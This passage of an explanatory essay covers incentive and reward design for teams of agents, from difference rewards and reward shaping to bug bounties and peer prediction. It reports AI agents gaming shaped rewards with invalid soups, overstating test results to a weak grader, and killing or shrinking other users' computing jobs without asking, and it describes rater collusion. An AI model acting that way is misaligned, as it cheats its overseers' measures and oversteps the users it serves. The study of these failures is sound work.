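All of this assumes that agents weigh their own share against their own costs. Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tested whether language models do. In the cleanest version of the test, a model could earn 0.35 by answering a question of its own, or pay a fee $k$ to discover which of a partner's options was unsafe and so make the team succeed. Success was worth 1 in total, of which the model received a share $\alpha$. A model that cared only about its own payoff would help when

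$$\alpha > 0.35 + k.$$

Below that boundary, helping was still good for the team but bad for the helper. Malenfant varied the share and the fee over 3,015 decisions per model. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never helped just below the boundary and always helped just above it. Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra helped in none of 405 decisions just below it and in 404 of 405 just above it.

Two models from Anthropic behaved differently. Fable 5 helped in 97.9 percent of the decisions where helping reduced its reward, even though it answered every question about the payoffs correctly. Claude Opus 4.8 did not fit the theory either, although the share at which it switched was off by only 0.03 on average. It helped in 46.3 percent of all the decisions where helping reduced its reward, but in only 14.8 percent of those just below the boundary. It must therefore have helped more often when its share was further below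 the boundary, which no payoff-maximiser would do.

A designer can't rely on Fable to be generous either. In a fuller version of the game, where the partner was also a live model, Fable chose to uncover the danger in 55.6 percent of cases when doing so was free and in 5.6 percent when it cost 0.15.

### Rewards that agree with the goal, and rewards an agent can learn from

Wolpert and Tumer (1999), in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, turned the economists' problem into an engineering one by asking what reward each learning machine in a system should pursue so that the whole system serves a given goal well. They point out that an engineer, who can choose those rewards, has much more freedom than a regulator, who must work with what people already want.

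Holmstrom's budget constraint also doesn't apply to the engineer. A reward in training is just a number, so the engineer can give each of four agents the entire output as its reward without having to find four times the money. This arrangement, called a team reward, gives each agent a reason to work at the efficient level.

Tumer and Wolpert, in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, describe two properties that a good individual reward needs. Let $G$ be the goal, $z_i$ the action of agent $i$, and $z_{-i}$ the actions of everyone else. Agent $i$'s reward $g_i$ is factored if, for any two actions $z_i$ and $z_i'$,

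$$g_i(z_i, z_{-i}) > g_i(z_i', z_{-i}) \iff G(z_i, z_{-i}) > G(z_i', z_{-i}).$$

An agent's reward agrees with the group's goal if a change in that agent's action raises the reward exactly when it raises the goal. A partner's payoff under equal sharing doesn't meet this condition, because between efforts of 1/4 and 1, more work raises the surplus but lowers the partner's own payoff.

The other property is learnability, which is roughly how much an agent's own choice changes its reward, divided by how much everyone else's choices change it. A team reward is always factored, but in a large team it is hard to learn from. Suppose each of 100 agents adds either 1 or 0 to the output, and the others are still choosing at random with equal odds. One agent's choice changes the team reward by 1, while the other 99 agents' choices give it a standard deviation of about 5. The agent can learn which action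 is better if it tries both often enough, but the number of trials it needs grows in proportion to the size of the team.

A difference reward removes most of this noise. It is the group's result minus what the result would have been had the agent done some fixed thing instead, usually nothing:

$$D_i = G(z_i, z_{-i}) - G(c_i, z_{-i}).$$

Here $c_i$ is the fixed action. The second term doesn't depend on what agent $i$ does, so $D_i$ rises and falls with $G$ whenever $i$ changes its action, which makes the reward factored. In the coin-flip example, the contributions of the other 99 agents cancel, and the agent's reward is its own contribution.

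### Ten agents and one resource

The difference between the kinds of reward is clearest when agents get in each other's way. Suppose ten agents each decide whether to use a shared resource, such as a computer cluster. If $x$ of them use it, each user gets $10 - x$, so the total is $x(10 - x)$. The total reaches its maximum of 25 at $x = 5$.

A selfish agent joins as long as it gains by joining. The ninth user still gets 1, so at least nine join. The tenth would get 0, so it has no reason to prefer either choice. The total is 9 if it stays out and 0 if it joins.

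Under a difference reward, a user gets the total with its participation minus the total without it:

$$x(10 - x) - (x - 1)(11 - x) = 11 - 2x.$$

The fifth user gets 1 and the sixth would get −1, so entry stops at five.

| Users | Value to each user | Total | Difference reward | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 24 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 | 1 | 4 |
| 6 | 4 | 24 | −1 | 5 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 | −7 | 8 |
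| 10 | 0 | 0 | −9 | 9 |

The selfish reward exceeds the difference reward by $(10 - x) - (11 - 2x) = x - 1$. Each user lowers the value of the resource by 1 for each of the $x - 1$ others, so this gap equals the harm that user does to them. A designer could get the same behaviour by keeping the selfish reward and charging each user a toll of $x - 1$. Wolpert, Tumer and Bandari relate the difference reward to the Groves mechanism, an economic scheme that pays each participant its marginal contribution to the total, in *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates*.

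If the toll is paid in real money, Holmstrom's budget problem returns. With five users, the toll collects 20 of the 25 the resource yields, leaving each user 1. If the operator divides the revenue equally among all ten agents, a sixth agent gets 2 by staying out. If it joins, it gets 4 from the resource, pays a toll of 5 and receives 3 as its share of the larger revenue. That also totals 2, so the rebate has removed its reason to stay out.

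A team reward would also stop entry at five, since the sixth user lowers the total from 25 to 24. But suppose a company had a hundred such groups and rewarded everyone with the company-wide total. While the agents were still deciding by coin flip, the 99 groups other than an agent's own would make that total vary by about 33 in either direction, and the agent's choice would change it by at most 9. With a difference reward, the other groups' totals cancel out.

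None of these rewards determines which five agents should go in. Identical agents with identical information tend to make the same choice, so too many or too few join. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports tests in which groups of nine identical agents could complete up to eight jobs. Groups running OpenAI's Sol completed 6.0 on average. They completed 5.1 when every prompt in a group contained the same number, and 7.25 when each agent got a different number. The overall split of requests between the options was nearly the same in the last two conditions, so the different numbers helped by spreading the agents more evenly within each group. They did not help groups running Anthropic's Haiku, which made the same choice in every condition.

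### How well do difference rewards work?

Difference rewards work very well in simulations. Tumer and Wolpert gave each of 100 agents a measuring device with a fixed error, and each agent decided whether to include its device in an average so that the errors would cancel. Agents with the team reward struggled to learn anything and did worse than a simple search program. The best results came from a difference reward that compared an agent's action with its average action instead of a fixed one. With 1,000 devices, agents with this reward beat the search program by a factor of up to twenty.

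In an experiment by Wolpert, Tumer and Bandari, 20 agents each chose a bin for one item, and the group's goal was to use as few bins as possible. With a difference reward, the agents used 3.3 bins on average, and 72 percent of runs came within one bin of the best result. With the team reward, they used 7.8 bins on average, and no run came that close.

Any fixed action gives a factored reward, but the choice of action can greatly affect speed. When Wolpert and colleagues simulated 100 people choosing music formats, a reward that compared each person with someone who chose no format was over a hundred times slower than one that compared them with someone who chose every format. *Strong Sub-Agents in a Monitored “Private” Channel Under a Weak RL Supervisor*, a student project by Park at Stanford, found that coding agents credited for their marginal effect on a weak grader's score overstated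 their true test results by 0.03, against 0.25 when each received the team's score or an individual grade.

However, a factored reward guarantees only that an agent's reward rises when its own change improves the goal, so it can miss improvements that require several agents to change together. Suppose a repair at a support desk is worth 10 if Ana writes the instructions and Ben tests them, and nothing if either step is missing. When both are idle, neither can raise the total alone, so both difference rewards are zero and both stay idle. Tumer and Wolpert acknowledge that a state no agent can improve alone may not be the best one when several agents can change together.

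The larger practical difficulty is knowing what would have happened without a given agent. A program that simulates bins can remove an item and count again, but the support manager can't rerun March without Ana. Any estimate of how the desk would have done without her is another measure that Ana may be able to influence, for example by keeping the only copy of a fix so that her absence would look disastrous.

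### Noise and the size of a team

For agents who are paid and dislike risk, a noisy team measure causes a different problem. Ray, in *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents*, published in December 2025, models a designer who sees only the sum of $n$ agents' efforts plus some noise, and who pays each agent a fixed amount plus $b$ for every unit of measured output. If a unit is worth $q$ to the designer, the best rate is

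$$b = \frac{q}{1 + r\,c\,V(n)},$$

where $r$ is the agents' dislike of risk, $c$ measures how costly their effort is, and $V(n)$ is the variance of the noise. Ray assumes that the noise grows faster than the team does, so larger teams get weaker incentives.

Suppose $q$, $r$ and $c$ are all 1 and $V(n) = 0.01n^2$. The best team has ten agents, each with a rate of $b = 0.5$. If the noise quadruples and the designer keeps all ten agents, the best rate falls to 0.2 and profit falls from 2.5 to 1. If the designer instead cuts the team to five, the best rate returns to 0.5 and profit is 1.25. Ray concludes that designers should respond to a noisier environment by changing the team's size, not the incentives. The abstract presents this as a general result, but the rate stays exactly constant only if the noise grows as a power of team size, as it does here. Otherwise the rate still falls, though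 less than it would in a team of fixed size.

Free-riding does not arise in this model because the designer has already dropped Holmstrom's requirement that payments to the agents add up to the value of their output. With ten agents each earning a bonus of 0.5 per unit of group output, an extra unit costs the designer 5 in bonuses and brings in 1. The designer recovers the money by charging each agent a fixed fee of 2.25 to work, the most an agent would agree to pay.

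Ray also adds a supervisor whose monitoring makes the measure less noisy. The supervisor gets a share of the same measured output, and monitors because less noise makes its own pay steadier. The workers' pay becomes steadier too, so they accept lower fixed wages.

How much of this applies to AI agents depends on whether they dislike risk. Ray defends the assumption that they do by arguing that a very low payoff might exhaust an agent's budget and shut it down. This could be true of an agent that pays for its own computing, but there is no obvious reason it would be true in general. If $r$ is zero, the best rate is $q$ at every team size and the supervisor has no reason to monitor anything. Noise would still slow an agent's learning from its reward, but for Tumer and Wolpert's reason instead of Ray's.

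### Rewards for steps along the way

Even a factored reward with little noise can be useless for training if the agents almost never succeed. Reward shaping addresses this by adding rewards for intermediate steps, such as picking up a dish on the way to serving a meal. But agents may learn to collect the added rewards without serving the meal.

Suppose a robot cook earns 3 whenever it picks up a dish. It can pick up the dish, put it back and pick it up again, earning 3 each time round. To prevent this, a designer can give every state of the kitchen a value $\Phi$, called its potential, and pay for changes in potential:

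$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $s$ and $s'$ are the states before and after a step, and $\gamma$ is the factor by which the agent discounts later rewards. If holding a dish has a potential of 3 and empty hands have a potential of 0, putting the dish back costs as much as picking it up earned, after discounting. Over a whole episode all the intermediate terms cancel. If the potential at the end is zero, what remains is $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the agent started. The shaping adds the same constant to every policy's payoff and so cannot change which policy is best.

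Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that potential-based reward shaping doesn't change which policies are optimal for a single agent. Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, extended the result to several agents. If the other agents' policies stay fixed, shaping doesn't change an agent's best reply, so the game has the same Nash equilibria with or without it. This holds even if only some agents receive the extra reward.

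Potential-based shaping preserves bad equilibria as well as good ones. If Ana and Ben's shared bonus makes an empty manual an equilibrium, it remains one after shaping. In a group of ten selfish agents, nine or ten still crowd into the shared resource. Shaping can help agents learn a game faster, but a designer who dislikes the game's equilibria has to change the underlying rewards.

The guarantee also doesn't determine which equilibrium the agents will reach. Devlin and Kudenko found that shaping changes what agents try early on, which in turn changes where they end up. This can be an advantage when the hints are good, and in two earlier applications it made better equilibria more likely. The proofs also assume that the potential of a state never changes during learning, a limitation Devlin and Kudenko pointed out themselves in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2012).

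Ordinary bonuses for events have no such guarantee, because an agent can repeat the event and collect the bonus each time without losing any of it. Designers still use them because a bonus for picking up a dish is much easier to write than a sensible potential for every state of a kitchen.

### Two chefs and a bonus for soup

Overcooked is a cooking game that researchers use to test cooperation. In the version studied in *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (Urgun and Gungor, 2026), two AI chefs together earn a reward of 20 for delivering a three-onion soup. In the Forced Coordination layout, a counter separates the chefs. One passes onions and dishes across it, and the other cooks.

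The chefs earned nothing when their only reward was for deliveries and was split equally. That reward agreed perfectly with the group's goal, but random actions almost never produce a finished soup, so the chefs had nothing to learn from.

The game's built-in reward shaping gives a chef a reward of 3 for putting an ingredient in a pot, 5 for taking cooked soup out of it and 3 for fetching a dish that will be needed. Only the chef who performs the action receives the reward. But the simulator allows cooking to start before the recipe is complete, and it gives the reward of 5 whether or not anyone can sell the soup. In 150 test episodes, chefs trained this way delivered 407 soups, all of which were invalid, and 386 contained a single onion.

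Across five training runs, the average return was 0.4, or about one valid soup in fifty episodes. When Urgun and Gungor gave the same rewards for the same events but split each reward equally between the chefs, the return was 65.6. The bonus for worthless soup remained, and the chefs still delivered 1.2 invalid soups per episode, but they also delivered about three valid ones. So that bonus can't have been the main reason for the failure. The cook had received all the reward for onions in the pot, while the supplier, whom the cook relied on for onions, had received none.

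A second test confirmed this with a better reward, which gave the cook 4.5 and the supplier 1.5 for each ingredient the cook placed. When Urgun and Gungor gave all 6 to the cook, keeping the team's total the same, the return fell by 67.7, again to 0.4, and useful ingredient placements fell from 13.8 to 2.1 per episode. The supplier had stopped supplying. Such a drop can happen only if each agent learns from its own reward, since an algorithm that trains all agents on the team's total can't distinguish the two schemes.

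The better reward came from a repair procedure. Urgun and Gungor recorded moments in the game when a chef could start cooking an incomplete recipe or pick up a worthless soup. For each one, they computed how much more reward a chef would get by doing so than by standing still. A positive gap means the scheme rewards the mistake. A language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, received these gaps along with the training records, edited the code that computes the rewards, and tested its edits in short training runs.

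| Reward | Gap for starting bad soup | Gap for picking up bad soup | Return | Invalid deliveries per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in shaping | 0.00 | +5.00 | 2.0 | 2.60 |
| Penalise both mistakes | −1.00 | −0.50 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| Also share credit for placing ingredients | −0.50 | +0.01 | 110.7 | 0.13 |
| Correct the pickup gap | −0.50 | −0.01 | 111.3 | 0.07 |
| Also credit the supplier for good soup | −0.50 | −0.01 | 128.7 | 0.27 |

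Penalising mistakes stopped the chefs from making invalid soup, but it also stopped everything else they did. They cooperated only once the supplier shared the credit for ingredients, though the same revision also added a small penalty for holding a dish too early. The last version produced more invalid soup than the one before it, but the procedure still selected it because it compares versions only by return.

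Each return in the table comes from a single training run. The winner averaged only 87.2 on fresh runs, though some drop is normal after picking the highest of several noisy scores. The repaired reward still had the best average, but with five runs each, its lead of about 22 over the plain equal split could be due to chance. The equal split got most of the benefit with one line of arithmetic and no language model. The same language model without the gap measurements did much worse, at 37.3, but it started from the broken built-in shaping, while some rival methods started from the equal split.

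The procedure did find a less obvious fault in another game, where two agents must both reach the same piece of food to collect it. The hand-written reward paid each agent for approaching the food nearest to itself, even when this took the pair further from any food they could reach together. After the repair, the return rose from 0.66 to 0.88 out of 1.

Each search ran only once per condition, with two agents and one language model. People also had to write the measurements for each game, so somebody had to know what a mistake looked like before the search began. A negative gap can also achieve little, as the second row of the table shows, because it compares only the immediate rewards of two actions.

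### One agent for each user

All these examples have one designer with one goal. But when people send their own AI agents to use a shared resource, each agent starts with its own user's goal, and nobody has designed rewards for the group. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams of such agents with a single coordinator agent that served all the users. The comparison covered 77 scenarios in four settings, and the teams did worse in all four.

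In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, a coordinator achieved 64 percent of the best possible value. A team whose agents could message each other achieved 30 percent, and a team whose agents could not achieved 7 percent.

In the transcripts, many agents in larger teams never acted, so their problem wasn't overuse, as it was for the ten agents crowding into one resource. The share of agents that ever acted fell from 66 percent in teams of 4 to 10 percent in teams of 16 with Claude Sonnet 5, and from 82 to 25 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol. Models from OpenAI and the Qwen family also killed or shrank other users' jobs without asking, between 3.9 and 7.1 times per episode. Episodes where this happened usually had higher scores. Total value, the goal that Paliskara and colleagues measured, was therefore not quite what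 most users would want from the system.

When personal assistants arranged a group order or booking, the coordinator honoured a user's special request about twice as often as the teams did. The agent that placed the order had been sent the request in at least 94 percent of cases, but had read it before ordering in only 47 to 67 percent. A software check that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages fixed 73 percent of the failed Opus episodes, while rerunning them without the check fixed 46 percent. A toll or a difference reward would not help an agent that hasn't read its messages.

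At a clinic with a full calendar, agents had been offering urgent patients a later date or a place on a waiting list instead of moving a routine appointment. Paliskara and colleagues told every agent not to do this, to act on information from other callers, and to book before ending the call. With these instructions, the success rate of Opus teams rose from 70.5 to 95.3 percent. The coordinator, without them, succeeded 84.3 percent of the time.

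Unlike the agents in a team, a coordinator has everyone's goals and everyone's information, and the main comparison can't separate the effects of the two. The fourth setting comes closest to testing goals alone. In it, four users wanted their code merged before a deadline, and there wasn't time to merge it all. Teams achieved about 80 percent of the best possible value, and coordinators a little over 90 percent. Each agent in a team had pushed to get its own user's code merged, and the order of merging had little to do with how important the code was. When Paliskara and colleagues told the Opus agents the release manager's order of priority, the team reached about 97 percent, with or without a leader. Sonnet agents without a leader also needed an instruction to drop the least important item. These last results come from only five episodes per scenario, and telling agents the group's priorities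 worked here partly because the agents were willing to let their own users lose out.

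## What happens when agents can collect the payment without doing the work?

Under the support manager's bonus for manual entries, Ana earns more by filing an empty entry than by writing a useful one. Agents can exploit a bonus like this whenever triggering the payment is easier than doing the work. Shortcuts include creating the problem that a bounty pays people to remove, submitting worthless claims in the hope that one gets paid, and copying other agents' answers when pay depends on agreement.

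### Making more of the problem

In 1902, fearing bubonic plague, the French colonial government in Hanoi paid residents one cent for each rat they killed and accepted a severed tail as proof. Officials soon noticed live rats without tails. Catchers were cutting off the tails and releasing the rats, which could then breed. According to the historian Michael Vann, who pieced the story together from colonial archives, some people on the outskirts of the city also raised rats for the bounty. Vann tells the story in Saigoneer's *How Hanoi's Infectious Rats and Impish Locals Bamboozled the French in 1902*, and he and Clarke retell it in the graphic history *The Great Hanoi Rat Hunt*.

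The better-known story of people breeding cobras in Delhi has much weaker support. The Friends of Snakes Society searched for evidence in 2025 and found no record from British India of anyone breeding cobras for a bounty or being prosecuted for it. It traced the story to an 1873 newspaper article that reported only an allegation. The Bombay Natural History Society investigated the rumours in 1887 and judged breeding in captivity "highly improbable". Madras did cut its snake bounty in 1873, but it did so to save money.

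Breeding is profitable when the bounty is higher than the cost of raising an animal and producing the proof. This makes it hard to eliminate rats with a bounty alone. Suppose a wild rat costs half a cent to catch while rats are common and 3 cents once they are rare, and raising one costs 2 cents. With a bounty of 1 cent, nobody would profit from breeding rats, but hunters would stop while there were still plenty left. A bounty of more than 3 cents would keep them hunting, but breeders would also make more than a cent per rat. The tailless rats were an easier problem to solve, since the government could have required the whole rat.

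### Carbon credits for a waste gas

A much larger case involved factories that made the refrigerant HCFC-22 and produced HFC-23 as a waste gas. Under the Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), a factory in a developing country earned one credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent in another gas, that it kept out of the atmosphere. Buyers in industrialised countries used the credits to cover their own emissions. HFC-23 is 11,700 times as potent as carbon dioxide, according to Carbon Market Watch (2011), so destroying one kilogram earned 11.7 credits.

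Factories could destroy HFC-23 for less than €1 per credit, while the price of a credit peaked above €24 in 2008, according to Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests*. The environmental group NRDC says in *The Curious Case of HFC-23* that plants were earning more from making and destroying the waste gas than from selling the refrigerant. By May 2011, 19 projects had received 288 million credits, about half of all the credits the CDM had issued.

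A carbon credit is meant to work like a difference reward, paying for the gap between a plant's emissions and what they would have been without the project. Nobody can observe what they would have been, so the CDM estimated it from each plant's past, and a plant could raise the estimate by making more waste. Schneider, Graichen and Stricker (2004), in *Submission to the CDM Executive Board on HFC-23 CDM projects*, told the scheme's board that they were "highly concerned" about this risk. The rules came to limit credits to the waste from each plant's historical output of refrigerant.

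The cap limited the total but gave plants a target. Carbon Market Watch (2010) found that yearly production very often just matched or exceeded the amount eligible for credits. Two plants had been producing less than that amount, so they had room to increase production to earn more credits. The ratio of waste to refrigerant also changed. Schneider (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, found that plants produced significantly less HFC-23 in periods when they could not claim credits for destroying it. The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA, 2010) describes two plants whose waste went up once they could earn credits. Differences in equipment between plants can't easily explain a change within the same plant.

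If a plant makes an extra tonne of HFC-23 and then destroys it, its own emissions don't change, but it can sell 11,700 credits, which let someone else emit 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

That doesn't settle whether the scheme as a whole harmed the climate. According to Carbon Pulse, a study by the research institute Resources for the Future found that some plants received too many credits and others too few, and that the two effects may have cancelled out. This is compatible with Schneider's finding, since some plants could have gamed the scheme while the rules gave others too few credits. The study's result depends on an estimate of how much waste the plants would have made without the scheme.

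The board later cut the credits for HFC-23 by two-thirds, but only for future crediting periods. In PR Newswire's *Massive climate subsidies to super greenhouse gas industry to continue*, campaigners complained that a project in Ulsan, South Korea, could still collect as many as 4.3 million credits under the old rules for a period of less than two years. They also argued that the reduced payment still rewarded making extra refrigerant. That is plausible, because the original payment was twenty times the cost of destroying the gas, and a third of it was still well above that cost. A payment close to the cost of destruction would have got the gas destroyed while leaving plants little reason to make more of it. The European Union stopped accepting the credits in 2013.

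### curl's bug bounty

If the designer pays for reports of a problem, an agent may be able to make up a report without producing the problem. curl is a free program for transferring data, with many billions of installations. In 2019 its developers began a bug bounty, which paid outsiders for finding security flaws. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) reports that the bounty paid $500 for a minor vulnerability and up to $10,000 for a critical one. By the time it closed at the end of January 2026, it had paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, or roughly $1,150 each on average.

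Sending a report is worthwhile for someone who cares only about the money when

$$pB > c,$$

where $B$ is the bounty, $p$ is the chance that the report is valid, and $c$ is the cost of producing it. For years, $c$ was high. Finding something that even looked like a vulnerability in curl took skill and many hours, so people with little chance of success mostly didn't try, and about one report in six was real. Then language models made it possible to produce a convincing report in minutes. If such a report has a 2 percent chance of earning $1,150, it is worth $23 to its sender, and a wrong one costs the sender nothing.

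Checking reports takes a lot of the developers' time. Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that three or four members of the project's security team read each report in mid-2025, and that each of them spent between half an hour and three hours on it. Each report therefore took between 1.5 and 12 hours of work. When one report in six was real, the team spent 9 to 72 hours for every vulnerability it confirmed. In 2025 the share of real reports fell below one in twenty, which raised the time to at least 30 to 240 hours. Some team members had only about three hours a week for curl.

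One report from May 2025 described an attack on curl's handling of the HTTP/3 protocol, but the function it cited as the cause did not exist, and the debugging output it included was fake. Stenberg thought many senders sincerely believed they were helping because they trusted what the AI had told them, which would mean they had overestimated $p$.

### What the developers tried first

Stenberg added a question to the submission form asking whether the reporter had used AI. This worked for three or four reports, then people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open a new account the next day. HackerOne, the platform that handled the reports, lowers a user's reputation score after a bad report, but newcomers had little to fear from this because they could also start again with a new account. Public ridicule helped somewhat.

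Several people suggested charging a fee that curl would refund for valid reports. With a deposit of $f$, a report is worth sending only if

$$pB - (1-p)f > c.$$

A $24 deposit would make the sender with a 2 percent chance lose money on average, even if the report took no time to write. A researcher whose reports are right half the time would lose an average of $12 per report and gain an average of $575. Stenberg still decided against a fee. He thought it hostile for an open project, and didn't want to deal with international payments, refunds and complaints. A deposit also does less to deter people who wrongly believe their report is good.

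Commercial platforms have been more willing to set such barriers. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) lists several. Cantina takes a deposit for each report and keeps it if the report is spam. Immunefi allows new researchers one report a day until one of their reports earns a payment. Others restrict or withhold payment from people with a poor record, or ban those who send reports in bulk. GitHub requires a working demonstration of the bug.

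These barriers also deter good researchers, and they don't affect attackers, who never file a report. Oyama and colleagues model a race in which researchers and attackers look for the same serious bugs. In their main example, stricter rules cut the number of expert researchers from about 26 to 9. Attackers then reach more bugs first, but the company has fewer reports to check. If checking is free, the company's profit falls from 36.9 to 35.7. The stricter rules raise profit only when checking costs more than about 0.21 per unit of researchers' effort, in the model's own units.

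That threshold can't be converted directly into dollars, and the model probably makes the rules look worse than they are. All the reports that the barriers remove in the model come from experts searching for serious bugs. The model leaves out the flood of junk from amateurs that the platforms were trying to stop. But platforms do lose good reports. Oyama and colleagues mention researchers who got no bounty for reporting leaked private keys, because the reviewers wanted proof that the keys worked and getting it would have required carrying out an attack.

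### After the money stopped

Stenberg hoped that ending the bounty would slow the flood of reports. On February 4, 2026, he wrote that early data suggested it "may not make much difference". By the end of that month the number of reports had fallen substantially, but curl had also moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub. It returned to HackerOne in March, still without a bounty, and reports soon arrived faster than ever. By April the quality of the reports was much better, as Stenberg (2026) describes in *High-Quality Chaos*.

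| Period | Bounty | Reports | Confirmed vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | Yes | Less than half the 2025 rate | About 1 in 6 |
| 2025 | Yes | About two a week in the first half | Under 5% |
| March–April 2026 | No | About twice the 2025 rate | 15–16% |

The quality of curl's bug reports improved after it stopped paying for them, but AI tools were improving at the same time. Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Copilot or Culprit?*, examined 120,918 bug reports from 101 open-source projects and found that a growing share of the reports involving AI were valid. Most of these were ordinary bug reports, for which projects rarely pay, so better tools probably account for much of curl's improvement.

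Evidence from other bounties is mixed on whether payment causes floods of junk reports. HackerOne told Stenberg that the number of reports to other paying open-source projects, including Ruby and Rails, had stayed flat or declined slightly while curl's shot up, so a bounty isn't enough to cause a flood. But Google's open-source bounty was still attracting junk in October 2026, when the company stopped accepting some kinds of report after a surge of invalid AI-generated ones, as Markovic (2026) reports in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*. Junk may well persist longer where projects pay for reports, but one company's experience is weak evidence for that.

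Recognition is also a reward, and people can try for it, too, without spending anything. Heise online's *Due to AI* reports that when the software company Nextcloud suspended its own payments, it promised to keep naming the people who submitted reports so that they would still get recognition.

### Good reports can be a problem too

In the months leading up to October 2026, curl received hundreds of vulnerability reports. All of them involved AI to some extent, and Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, called them typically accurate. A project that refused AI-assisted reports would therefore now refuse nearly all the real ones. Even before the bounty ended, Stenberg had used AI tools to find more than 100 bugs that other methods had missed.

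Even reports of real bugs often overstate their severity. In November, Anthropic's scanning service sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities. The developers confirmed five. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three weren't bugs, and the last had the problem backwards, so the proposed fix would have introduced the vulnerability (Stenberg, 2026, *curl on OSS-Scanner*). When curl still offered a bounty, Stenberg blamed the $10,000 top prize for the fact that every report was labeled critical. But curl's developers had asked for this scan and offered no bounty for it, which suggests that AI tools overstate severity even without a prize.

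Liu and colleagues found that reports had more than twice the odds of being valid when AI had helped reproduce the bug, but not when it had helped write the report. A designer might therefore ask for a reproducer, a small program that triggers the bug. Reproducers used to take considerable skill to write, so requiring one would have deterred idle reporters, but Stenberg says they now take "a prompt or two". They are still useful because developers can run them and see what happens, though developers do have to take that step. In Liu and colleagues' data, maintainers rejected 24 percent of AI-generated reproducers, compared with 5 percent of the others.

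The remaining problem is the volume of reports. One week in October, curl received about ten new reports a day, according to Stenberg's weekly email of October 24, 2026. Since October 26, the project has asked people to report minor vulnerabilities in public so that more volunteers can help check them, which gives attackers a slightly longer head start on those flaws. In his slides for a talk that month, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) quoted figures from Contrast Security, which sells security software. An AI scan of a large application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings, or about 9 cents per finding. Having engineers review each one for half an hour would cost $128,000, or about $36 per finding.

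The computer scientist Donald Knuth has the same problem on a smaller scale. He has long credited the first reader to find an error in certain books with $2.56. In November 2026 he stopped looking at new reports until he could publish updated lists of known errors. Knuth (2026), in *Moratorium*, blamed language models for the volume of reports, and found from a random sample that the vast majority of recent ones repeated errors someone else had already sent in. Paying only the first finder avoids duplicate payments, but Knuth still has to read every report to identify the new ones.

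### Paying raters to agree

Checking takes a lot of work, so a designer may try to get the agents to check one another. Suppose the support manager hires two raters to judge whether closed tickets were really solved. The manager can't tell whether a rating is right, so the manager uses agreement as a proxy for truth and pays the raters when their ratings match.

Suppose each rater who looks at a ticket gets the right answer 90 percent of the time, and that their mistakes are independent. Two honest raters agree when both are right or both are wrong:

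$$0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82.$$

If two agents are rewarded for agreeing on whether tickets are solved, they can both answer "solved" every time without opening any. This is a form of collusion, in which agents coordinate to raise their rewards at the expense of the goal.

Raters can gain by lying even without colluding. Suppose 95 percent of tickets really are solved. Because unsolved tickets are rare and raters make mistakes, when one rater thinks a ticket is unsolved, the chance that the other rater thinks so too is only 36 percent. If the other rater is honest, answering "solved" therefore earns the payment 64 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for telling the truth. Raters who follow this incentive will tell the manager that tickets needing attention have been solved.

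Economists and computer scientists have designed payment rules, called peer prediction, to fix this. In the method that Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005) proposed in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, the designer treats each rating as a forecast of what the other rater will say, and pays according to how accurate the forecast turns out to be. In the example, "unsolved" becomes a forecast that the other rater will say "unsolved" with probability 36 percent, and "solved" becomes a forecast of 10 percent. If the forecast probability is $q$, the payment could be

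$$1 - (x - q)^2,$$

where $x$ is 1 if the other rater says "unsolved" and 0 otherwise. A rater who sees an unsolved ticket now expects 0.77 from telling the truth and 0.71 from answering "solved", provided the other rater is honest. Honesty has become a Nash equilibrium.

But always answering "solved" is also an equilibrium, and it pays better. Two honest raters average 0.89 per ticket, while two who always say "solved" get 0.99.

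Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, proposed a way to remove that advantage. Raters judge several tickets, and the designer pays them based on how often they agree about the same ticket, minus how often their answers match across different tickets. Raters who always say "solved" have a rate of 100 percent on both measures, so they earn nothing. If half of all tickets are solved, honest raters agree 82 percent of the time on the same ticket and 50 percent of the time across different tickets, for a score of 32 points.

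Raters can still get around this by basing their answers on an easily checked feature that varies from ticket to ticket. If they call every long ticket "unsolved" and every short one "solved", and half the tickets are long, they agree on every shared ticket and half of the unrelated ones, for a score of 50. AI raters may not need to plan this. Two copies of the same model are likely to make many of the same mistakes, and the rule rewards matching answers equally whether they are right or wrong.

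### A laboratory test

*Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) tested whether real people would find these equilibria, in the first controlled online experiment on a peer-prediction rule. Players in small groups repeatedly received private information, reported it or something else, and got a payment that depended on the others' reports. Many groups learned to coordinate on reports that contained no information, even in some versions where the designers had removed some of the uninformative equilibria or made them pay less than honesty. When pay didn't depend on the reports, most players consistently told the truth.

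The peer-prediction rule therefore made reports worse than no incentive. However, the players were given their information, so honest reporting took no effort. Designers usually want peer prediction for jobs where a rater has to work to learn the answer, and a flat payment gives the rater no reason to do that work. The experiment shows that people can find the profitable lie, but it did not test how a flat payment would have done if learning the answer had taken effort.

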